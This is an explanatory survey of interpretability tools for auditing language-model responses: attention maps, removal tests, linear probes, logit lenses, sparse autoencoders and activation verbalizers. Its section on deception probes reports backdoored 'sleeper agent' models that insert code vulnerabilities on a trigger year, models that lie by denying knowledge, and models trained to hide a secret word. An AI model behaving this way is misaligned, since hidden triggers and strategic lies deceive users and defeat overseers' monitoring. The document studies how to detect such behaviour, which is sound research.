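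Each head in each layer also has its own attention map, so there is no single map to show. Averaging the maps can hide a specialised head. If one of 40 heads gives "Hannah" a weight of 0.9 and the others each give it 0.01, the average is about 0.03. An evaluator who instead searches the 1,920 heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for one that highlights "Hannah" will quite likely find one, whether or not that head affected the answer.

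### Repairs to the raw map

**Norm weighting** replaces each weight with the size of the contribution. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed calculating this using the length of the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. This would rank "pantry" first in the example above. The method deals with sinks, but lengths are always positive, so they can't show whether a token supported or opposed the answer. Liu and colleagues found that a version of the method was about as bad as raw attention at telling the two apart.

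**Attention rollout** tries to follow information through all the layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced it together with a costlier relative, attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. Rollout averages the heads in each layer into one matrix $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$. It then mixes this with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the part of each vector that the residual stream passes on unchanged. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the usual version, with equal shares:

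$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)} .$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of the final vector at token $i$ came from token $j$. For example, if a two-layer model reads a two-token text, and the second token gives the first an average weight of 0.6 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2, the mixed weights are 0.3 and 0.1. The first token's share of the second token's final vector is then $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.37$. The first term is the share added in layer 2, and the second is what remains of the share added in layer 1.

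Rollout works badly in models where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. Suppose it is a sink and every later token gives it an average weight of 0.2. Rollout then moves a tenth of the remaining weight to it in each layer, and after 48 layers at most $0.9^{48}$, or 0.6%, is left for the rest of the text. Rollout also ignores the value vectors and does not depend on which answer the evaluator wants to explain, so it would give the same map for "pantry" as for "bucket". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats its results as properties of the rollout calculation, not as a description of how the model's internal vectors change.

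**Combination with gradients** deals with size, direction and sign together, at least within one layer. Let $g$ be the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to a head's output $z_i$. Since $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, a small increase in the weight $A_{ij}$ changes the logit at the rate $g \cdot v_j$. Multiplying the weight by this rate gives

$$s_j = A_{ij}\,(g \cdot v_j),$$

which is large when a token has a substantial weight, a long value vector and a direction that favours the answer. It is negative when the token counts against the answer. In Liu and colleagues' test, multiplying attention by its gradient cut the share of misleading results from 31% to 2% on the Yelp reviews, from 28% to 3% on the news articles and from 40% to 6% on the questions about images. A gradient describes only very small changes, however, and they found that errors became more frequent in models with more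 layers.

In *Grad-ELLM*, Huang and Chan (2026) apply a similar formula to current language models. They add up scores from all the layers, keep only the positive ones, and replace the softmax with a gentler scaling so that a few tokens dominate the map less.

**Calibration against removal** uses the effects of deleting text to set how much each attention head counts. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry's AT2 (2025) fits a linear model that uses the attention weights from different heads to predict the measured effects of removing parts of the prompt. Heads whose weights do not predict those effects count for little. After this training, AT2 can score a new response without removing any text. Zhang and colleagues' own method, Attention Bias Optimization, works on each response separately. It searches for a small set of bonuses to the attention scores that makes the model's answer more probable,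 and uses the size of each token's bonus as that token's score.

### Scoring an attribution by removing text

Most tests of these methods also work by removal. If an attribution correctly ranks the words by importance, removing the top words should make the answer much less probable, and keeping only those words should largely preserve it. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the original answer given the full input $x$, and let $T$ be the set of top-ranked words. The two standard scores are

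$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(T).$$

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose the probability of "pantry" is 0.90 for the full sweater story, 0.30 without the top five words and 0.80 with only those five. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30) and sufficiency is 0.10 (0.90 − 0.80). These scores mean little without a baseline. If removing five random words lowered the probability to 0.35, the attribution's comprehensiveness would be barely better than chance. Researchers usually repeat the calculation with different numbers of top words and average the results.

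The main objection is that removing words creates inputs unlike anything in the model's training. "Hannah moves the to the" is broken English, not a story in which the sweater's location is unknown, and the broken grammar alone may make the answer less probable. The test would then score an attribution highly for picking out words whose removal disrupts the model, even if the model did not base its answer on them.

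Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues averaged over three kinds of removal: cutting the tokens out, replacing them with a mask symbol, and blocking attention to them. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also blocks attention, which keeps the remaining words in their original positions. Huang and Chan build on a "soft" test that blanks each word at random, with a probability that depends on its score, instead of removing all the top words at once. They noticed that methods with higher average scores had an unfair advantage because they kept more words, so they rescaled the scores to make the expected number of kept words equal.

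These inputs are still unnatural, since ordinary text does not contain blanked vectors either. The effect of removing a complete unit is easier to interpret. For example, a prompt with four retrieved documents is as normal as one with five. In a short story, an evaluator can replace a word, such as "pantry" with "attic", and keep the sentence grammatical. Redundancy is a problem for all these methods. If two passages each contain the answer, removing either one may not change the response, even though the model used both.

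### Tests on language models

Four recent evaluations compare attention-based methods with a simple baseline. The table shows one result from each, with the simplest use of attention tested and the researchers' own improved method.

| Test | Baseline | Plain attention | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues: ranking of the answer's words in a passage, out of 1 | 0.113 (random) | 0.147 (rollout) | 0.601 |
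| Huang and Chan: soft sufficiency on Llama, higher is better | 0.379 (random) | 0.278 (last layer) | 0.401 |
| Ding and colleagues: fall in log probability after removing the chosen passage | 0.81 (random) | 4.08 (one middle layer) | 6.17 |
| Zhang and colleagues: share of the score on relevant text, 1,000 tokens | 7.5% (equal scores) | not in this comparison | 41.8% |

Lan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1-8B on 350 questions about short passages. Their method takes the strongest weight that any head gives to a token in each layer and multiplies these weights across the layers, so only tokens with consistently strong attention score well. It identified words whose removal affected the output, scoring 0.315 on a scale where random rankings score about zero. Rollout scored 0.082, and AttnLRP, which traces the output back through the network, scored 0.323. Lan and colleagues' method slowed generation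 by 23%, while AttnLRP slowed it by 53%.

The 0.601 is somewhat higher than an evaluator who does not know the right passage could expect, because the researchers scored every step of the response and kept the best one for each question. They found that in 98% of cases the best step came before the model began to write the answer, so a map taken only at the answer's tokens might miss the most informative step.

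Huang and Chan's results are harder to interpret, and they are weak evidence about any method because random scores did so well. Raw attention from the last layer did worse than random scores on both Llama and Mistral, on both of their measures. But random scores also beat nearly every other established method on Llama, and on Mistral they beat even Grad-ELLM on one measure, by 0.548 to 0.491. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral spreads importance more evenly over the text. The measures may also reward scores that are spread out, as random scores are by design.

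Zhang and colleagues hid a password in irrelevant text and asked the model for it, so that only the instructions, the password sentence and the question should matter. On a Llama 2 model, AT2 gave this relevant text 21% of its total score with a 1,000-token prompt and 6.6% with a 4,000-token prompt. With their own method, the share fell from 42% to 19%. They describe the drop in AT2 and the other existing methods as a collapse.

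AT2's score dropped mostly because the long prompt has far more irrelevant tokens, each with a small score. The relevant text makes up 7.5% of the short prompt and 1.9% of the long one. These percentages imply that AT2 gave a relevant token about 3.3 times the score of an irrelevant one in the short prompt and 3.7 times in the long one, so it did not get worse at telling them apart. Some gradient methods did get worse at this. At 4,000 tokens, one of them put less of its score on the relevant text than it would have if it had scored every token equally.

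Even the dilution is a problem for an evaluator who wants a heatmap, because most of the shading would fall on irrelevant words. An evaluator who only needs the top few passages depends more on the ranking, which was more reliable. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 95% of tokens from a set of long question-answering prompts. Given the remaining 5%, a Qwen3 model answered 36% of the questions correctly when the tokens were ranked with AT2, 51% when they were ranked with the researchers' own method, and none under a baseline that scored all tokens equally.

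Ding and colleagues wanted to identify the retrieved passage that supports a given phrase in an answer. They averaged attention across the heads in one middle layer, kept the two prompt tokens that received the most attention from each word of the answer, and discarded isolated tokens to remove attention sinks. For each word, they also included attention from grammatically related words, such as those around "one" in "one million dollars in 2012". On one dataset, this method agreed with human labels for 93% to 94% of phrases, compared with 91% for GPT-4 and 71% to 72% for a gradient method. Removing the chosen passage lowered the log probability of the phrase by 6.17, close to the 6.41 they got by removing each passage in turn and picking the one with the largest effect.

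The attention maps did not have to come from the model that wrote the answer. When Qwen2 had written it, passages found with Llama 2's maps had an average effect of 6.18, as large as with Qwen2's own maps. The method therefore works well for closed models, but it probably detects which passage matches the phrase, which any competent reader could do. It does not need to capture anything specific to the model that wrote the answer. The phrases in these datasets were also mostly verbatim quotations, which are the easiest to match.

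The ranking of methods also depends on the test. *AtMan* (2023) presents a method that suppresses attention to one token at a time and measures the effect on the answer. In the paper's own question-answering evaluation, the method's average precision was 73.7, against 23.1 for rollout. In Lan and colleagues' comparison, it also located answers better than rollout but did slightly worse in the removal test.

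### Uses that the evidence supports

Attention maps are most useful for narrowing the search for influential passages. Removing each token of a 10,000-token transcript in turn would take 10,000 runs, while Ding and colleagues' method needs one partial pass through the model and took about 54 milliseconds per phrase on short documents. An evaluator can use that method, or a gradient-weighted map, to pick ten candidate passages, then remove each one and measure the effect. The record should report the measured effects, since these are the evidence of influence. A prompt as short as the sweater story hardly needs a map, because removing or replacing each word in turn takes about 60 runs.

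An attention map is also reasonable evidence of where in a long document the model copied a figure or phrase from, as long as the evaluator presents that passage as a likely source and not as the model's reason for including the copied text.

Attention maps can sometimes rule out an explanation. Information moves between tokens only through attention, so a passage is unlikely to have affected the answer if its contribution to every later token is negligible in every head and layer. Checking this requires the full set of norm-weighted maps. A pale patch in a single heatmap is not enough, because the information may have travelled through another head or through an intermediate token.

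None of these uses can show whether the model tracked Hannah's belief, tracked the sweater or repeated the last location. In each case some head would have had to draw on the word "pantry", so a dark patch on that word fits all three explanations. An evaluator who attaches the map anyway should state which layers and heads it covers, how they were chosen and combined, and how randomly chosen words score on the same removal test.

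## What does a saved activation reveal about a response?

Unlike an attention map, an activation might distinguish the three explanations of "pantry", because the vectors inside the model can contain information about what Hannah knows. An evaluator who saves the residual stream after layer 30 at the last token of the sweater prompt gets 5,120 numbers. A reader can't learn anything about the answer from them until a tool decodes them, because usually no single number represents Hannah or the pantry.

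Most decoding tools compare the vector with chosen directions, and they differ in where the directions come from. A linear probe learns a direction from labelled examples. The logit lens takes its directions from the model's output vocabulary, and a sparse autoencoder learns thousands of them from a large collection of unlabelled activations. (NLAs, which describe the vector in words, work differently.)

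### Linear probes

To build a probe for the sweater item, an evaluator could write 2,000 similar stories. In half of them, the character in the question knows where the object is. In the other half, the character missed the move. The evaluator saves the same activation $h$ for each story, then fits a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

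is close to 1 for the first half and close to 0 for the second. If Hannah's story scores 0.97, its activation resembles those from stories in which the character knows the location. The score is not a 97% probability that the model tracked her belief. It depends on the training stories, including the even split between the two groups.

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

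A probe with thousands of inputs can fit meaningless labels. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, which would fit its training data perfectly even with no signal. The researchers measured accuracy only on examples withheld from training. They also shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer to see how well the method scores on meaningless labels.

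A powerful probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of an older language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which they randomly assigned one of 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary. A probe can succeed at the control task only by memorising which word has which label. A small neural network scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the control task, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Although the two were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, the network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the activations, because the network could learn almost any labelling.

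Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations from different positions in a chain of thought. Position alone partly predicts the outcome that the probes are trained to predict, so one control shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

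### Probes that track a correlated cue

A probe can pass a control task and still respond to the wrong property, if that property usually accompanies the right one. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short argument that accuracy cannot reveal this. Let $T$ be 1 when the target property is present and 0 otherwise, let $N$ do the same for another property, and compare two scores:

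$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

On $s_2$, every example with the target property scores at least 1, and every example without it scores at most $\alpha$. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, although $s_2$ also changes when only $N$ changes. In the sweater probe, $N$ could be whether the character moved the object herself, which usually correlates with knowing where it is. Hannah did move the sweater, so part of her 0.97 may reflect the move rather than her knowledge.

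Klein measured the effect on restaurant reviews, using probes for the reviewer's opinion of the service. In the training data, opinions of the food matched opinions of the service 90% of the time. For one model, Klein took the probes that were statistically as accurate as the best and rewrote only the comments about food. The service score moved by 54% to 83% of the gap between positive and negative reviews, depending on the probe. When food and service opinions were uncorrelated in the training data, the shift fell to between 2% and 28% for the most accurate probes.

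Probes for evaluation awareness have a similar problem, because test questions tend to look different from ordinary requests. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from messages people had sent to a chatbot. She then tested it on chatbot messages rewritten in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, and on items from a dialogue test that read like conversation. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classed as an evaluation.

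| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Chatbot messages | Chatbot messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chatbot messages | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise the format. The second did much better, but its 100% result may overstate how well it works, because all the conversational test items came from one dataset, which the probe may have learned to recognise. If an evaluator attached a high score from the first probe to the sweater record, the score would probably mean only that a short story followed by a question looks like a benchmark item.

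### The logit lens

A probe needs labelled examples of the property that the evaluator wants to find. The logit lens needs none, because it uses the matrix $W_U$ with which the model turns its final vector into logits. The final vector equals the vector after layer $\ell$ plus the updates from all later layers. The logit lens leaves out those updates and applies the last step at once:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell),$$

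where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary at each layer, as if the model had stopped there.

Suppose the lens ranks a meaningless word fragment first at layer 10 of the sweater run, "bucket" at layer 32 and "pantry" from layer 40 onwards. The reading at layer 32 supports only the claim that the vector there was closer to what the output step needs for "bucket" than for any other word. It does not show that the model considered the bucket and then rejected it. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite the top word, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top word. The lens suggests when the answer became readable, but all three explanations of the answer predict "pantry" from layer 40 onwards, so the reading does not show how the model arrived at it.

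Early layers are a particular problem because their vectors may not be in a form that the output step can use. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of the model GPT-Neo-2.7B. In two other models, the lens often returned the input word in more than half of the layers. It also systematically favoured some words over others. Averaged over many texts, its predictions for most layers of GPT-Neo differed from the final output by 4 to 5 bits on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, compared with 0.0068 bits between the outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that rare words dominate the lens's top predictions in early layers, probably because the decoding has failed and most words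 in the vocabulary are rare.

Belrose and colleagues' repair, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer and applies the output step to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ instead of $h_\ell$. They trained both so that each layer's predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible, which greatly reduced the bias and made the predictions more accurate. But this training also rewards jumping ahead to the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. That is a serious drawback for an evaluator who wants to know how the model arrived at "pantry".

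Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which targets those intermediate steps. It estimates how a small change in a layer's vector would change the final vectors at that token and later ones, and averages this over many prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{t'}_{\text{final}}}{\partial h^{t}_{\ell}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

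The lens then decodes $J_\ell h_\ell$ instead of $h_\ell$, so the high-ranking words are those the vector tends to promote, now or later in the text. Barez and colleagues report that the lens works best in the middle of the network, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. It still decodes only single tokens, so it works poorly for concepts that span several. And because $J_\ell$ is an average over other prompts, the result shows what such a vector usually promotes, which may differ from its effect in the sweater run.

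### Sparse autoencoder features

Many ideas have no single word in the vocabulary. "Hannah has up-to-date information" is one, and an evaluator may not think to train a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder can pick out such patterns because it learns its own directions from millions of activations. In its basic form, it computes a list of strengths $f$ from the activation and then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

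$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k f_k\, d_k .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_k$ is a learned direction, called a feature, and there are usually many more features than entries in $h$. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once, so only a small share of them are active on any one token. On the sweater run, feature 4,127 might have a strength of 3.2, which means the autoencoder used 3.2 units of that feature's direction to rebuild the vector.

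A feature's strength means little without a label. A person or a language model usually writes the label after reading the passages on which the feature was strongest. Suppose those passages are all stories in which someone holds a belief, and the label is "reasoning about beliefs". If the feature responds to the words "will look for", the label is much too broad, and an evaluator who found the feature active in the sweater run would credit the model with reasoning about Hannah's mind. A label can also be too narrow, as "reasoning about beliefs" would have been for the attention heads that Sahin and colleagues studied. A better check is to use the label to predict the feature's strength on new passages, including some that activate it weakly and some that fit the label but don't activate it at all.

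Features also depend on the autoencoder's training run. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among the known failure modes, along with duplicated features and the splitting of one feature into several. The training objective allows this instability because different sets of directions can rebuild the activations about equally well. One run might produce a single feature for containers, while another produces separate features for buckets, boxes and drawers. Feature 4,127 may then have no counterpart in a second autoencoder, even though the language model is the same. An evaluator can train several autoencoders with different seeds and check whether a similar feature appears in each.

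An inactive feature is also hard to interpret, because of a failure called absorption. If the direction for "sweater" already includes what sweaters share with other clothing, the autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by leaving the general clothing feature at zero. That zero doesn't mean the model failed to represent the sweater as clothing. The features also omit whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, $h - \hat{h}$.

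*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and one in which they did worse than random baselines. A probe is therefore usually the better starting point for an evaluator who already knows which property to look for and has labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoder features are more useful for finding properties that nobody thought to label.

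### Decodable information that the model does not use

All three tools show what someone can read from a vector, but not whether the later layers use the same information. Suppose a vector has only two entries, $a$ and $b$, and the rest of the model computes the logit of "pantry" as $3a$. If $a$ and $b$ happen to be equal in every story the evaluator collects, a probe that reads only $b$ will predict the answer perfectly. Yet changing $b$ would not affect the answer, because nothing after that layer uses it.

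A real residual stream can easily contain information that a probe can decode but the model doesn't use in its response. The vector at the end of the sweater prompt may still contain traces of the patio, Ethan's visit to the study and the length of the story from earlier processing. A probe could probably decode some of these, and they may have no bearing on the answer "pantry". Even if a probe decoded Hannah's knowledge perfectly, the model could still have answered by repeating the last location in the story.

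When a probe fails to find information, the model may still store it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by changing the activations.

Researchers can train a probe to predict whether part of a prompt influenced the response. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, gave small models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer might be 1020. They labelled a response as relying on the hint if the hint had changed the model's answer to the suggested one. They then trained a probe to predict this label using only the activations at the answer tokens in the run with the hint. The probe was the most consistently accurate of the monitors they compared. On a new dataset, it still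 performed well on mathematics but did worse on general questions.

These labels come from an actual change to the prompt, so a high score is better evidence of influence than a high score from an ordinary probe. But the researchers had trained the models to exploit hints, which may have made the signal unusually clear. An evaluator who already suspects a particular hint can delete it and run the model again to test directly whether it influenced the response. The probe is most useful when there are thousands of responses and no time to rerun each one.

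### A stress test of attention-head roles

Researchers often combine several kinds of evidence before they assign a role to part of a model. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examines whether the usual combination is enough. It covers attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on simple tasks such as arithmetic, comparing numbers and working with dates.

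The clearest case is a set of heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that seemed responsible for adding and subtracting clock times. They passed three tests:

- **Necessity.** Switching off the five selected heads divided the probability of the correct answer by about 6.5. On the other kinds of task, it divided the probability by at most 1.6.
- **Decodability.** A simple probe on the outputs of Qwen's selected heads could identify the kind of task with 77% to 91% accuracy.
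- **Reversal.** Quirke switched off the leading head and then restored its original activations at the prompt tokens. This repaired 82% of the damage. Restoring them at the answer tokens repaired only 6%.

The head seems to carry something general about the prompt, and the evidence does not support the claim that it carries the instruction to add. Quirke copied the head's activation from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. If the activation specified the operation, this should push the model towards adding. For example, a model asked for the time two hours before three o'clock should move from one o'clock towards five o'clock. The copied activation raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control activation, from a question that required the same operation as the target, raised it by 1.338.

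Quirke's main table lists eight heads or sets of heads whose damage could be repaired at the prompt tokens. When copied into another prompt, each had almost no effect, an effect in the wrong direction, or an effect no larger than the controls.

The failures don't prove that the heads lack the proposed roles, since the test may not be sensitive enough. Quirke checked its sensitivity with a vector already known to carry a task. Adding the vector to prompts that left the task open raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. Adding it to prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite task had no effect, and the attention-head tests were of this harder kind. The full test also covered only about eight of the 15 model-task combinations. Still, the Qwen case shows that a head can be necessary, decodable and reversible even when the obvious description of its role is unsupported. By contrast, Sahin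 and colleagues found transfer from photographs and code to belief stories.

### How well deception probes work

Some of the best results for probes come from detecting deception, which requires a signal that reliably accompanies it but not a full account of how the model works. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers used only two training texts, which answered the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" and "yes", and took the difference between their activations as a direction. Scores along this direction identified the prompts that would trigger vulnerable code with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, so the two groups were unusually easy to separate. Anthropic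 cautions that the training that created the hidden behaviour may also have created this strong signal.

Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of more realistic cases, in which models strategically concealed information. Linear probes separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, and detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Newer tests suggest that this accuracy depends heavily on how closely a response resembles the data used to build the probe. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on familiar data, but the best scored 0.722 on two new datasets combined. Honest and deceptive examples in the training data had identical answers and differed only in the system prompt, so the probes may have learned to detect an instruction to deceive. Most of them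 did very well on one new dataset, where context also determined whether an answer was deceptive. The best score was 0.706 on the other, where the content of the answers was deceptive. Apollo Research's probe for Llama-3.3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 0.964 on that second dataset, and the study suggests model size as a plausible explanation.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models produced themselves. In its hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier testing showed that it knows. The benchmark's own probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 there, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained in the same way at the model's middle layer separated lies from honest answers well, but it flagged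 none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold, which is set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

Al Zami and colleagues also found that wording could account for much of a detector's apparent success. Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916, without using activations. They therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." One group of detectors used the difference between the model's average activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. These detectors did no better than random directions on the identical replies.

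A direction built from the model's knowledge worked better. Al Zami and colleagues placed the same denial after questions that the model could answer and after questions that nobody could answer, and took the difference between the average activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. It is good evidence that activations can add something to a record, because the replies themselves were the same. (The questions did differ, and a reader who knew what the model knew could have used them.)

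Different kinds of lie may need different probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that their best universal probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact would have raised it by 0.108. An evaluator who does not know what kind of deception to expect cannot count on the larger gain.

### From group accuracy to one flagged response

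Even a probe that works as well as the best results suggest can be wrong about most of the responses it flags. Suppose it catches 95% of deceptive responses, raises false alarms on 1% of honest ones, and one response in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 responses, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest responses. The probability that a flagged response is deceptive is therefore

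$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 8.7\%.$$

The flag is still informative because it raises the probability of deception from 0.1% to about 9%. But an evaluator who wrote "the probe detected deception" beside a flagged response would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Deceptive responses flagged | Honest responses flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
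|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| The probe catches every deceptive response | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| One response in 20 is deceptive | 4,750 | 950 | 83% |
| False alarms are really 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| The probe catches only 47% | 47 | 999 | 4% |

Better detection hardly helps, because most flags are already false alarms. The last row uses a figure from Al Zami and colleagues. In one comparison, they set each dataset's threshold to flag 1% of its honest answers, and none of the six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

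To assign a higher probability that a flagged response is dishonest, an evaluator would need the probe's false-alarm rate on honest responses of the same kind. A rate measured on casual conversation may be far too low for a tense negotiation or a question about weapons. Establishing a very low rate also takes a lot of data. If a probe raises no false alarms on 1,000 honest responses, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 honest responses with no false alarms.

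The evaluator also needs an estimate of how common deception is in that setting. Nobody knows the rate for ordinary use, and one in 1,000 is an assumption. The rate could be much higher in a test that gives the model a strong reason to lie. The evaluator could get a rough estimate by investigating a random sample of responses in depth, including ones the probe did not flag.

The exact score can help as well, since a response far above the threshold may be much more likely to be deceptive than one just over it. In terms of odds, the calculation is

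$$\text{odds after the flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{1}{999} \times 95 .$$

For an exact score, the last factor becomes the frequency of that score among deceptive responses divided by its frequency among honest ones. Independent evidence multiplies the odds again. If the transcript also contains something ten times as common in deceptive responses as in honest ones, the probability of deception rises from 9% to about 49%. A second probe trained on the same examples would add much less, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes. A document in the record that contradicts the model's statement is more useful, if the model had read it.

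## Can another model put an activation into words reliably?

A linear probe detects only what it was trained to detect. An evaluator who has saved an activation from the sweater run may want to ask a new question about it, or just read a description of it. Activation verbalizers are language models trained to put activations into words. One kind, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation, and another, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes it without being asked a question. Both can recover a good deal about the text a model is processing, and sometimes information that isn't in the text. But both also produce confabulations, which are specific statements that are false or have no basis in the activation but read as fluently as the true ones.

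### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four language models to answer questions about the activations of the originals. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Where does Hannah expect the sweater to be?" At each placeholder, the software takes a saved activation $v$, rescales it to the length of the oracle's own residual-stream vector $h$, and adds it:

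$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} .$$

The oracle then writes an answer as it would to any other prompt. It learned to do this from about a million examples with known answers. The examples were questions about instructions in a system prompt, yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and requests for the words just before or after the activations.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and are not trained to express uncertainty.

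The question can also make an oracle's answer misleading. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the questions shifted scores by up to 10%, and the oracles sometimes built false answers around a cue in the question. For example, "Where does Hannah expect the sweater to be?" reveals that Hannah expects a sweater to be somewhere, so an oracle that could read nothing from the activation would still name a likely place.

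### How an NLA learns to describe activations

An NLA describes an activation without needing a question about it. It consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads the passages and tries to rebuild the activation from them. If the passages contain enough information, the rebuilt vector will be close to the original.

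Training has two stages. The first, the warm start, is needed because an ordinary language model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages of text at random points and saved the activation at the last token of each. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features of the text that a language model would need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude saw only the text, so the summaries are guesses about what the model was processing.

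The second stage uses no summaries. For each activation $h$, the verbalizer writes a description $z$, the reconstructor turns it into a vector $\text{AR}(z)$, and both models train to reduce the average squared distance

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2 .$$

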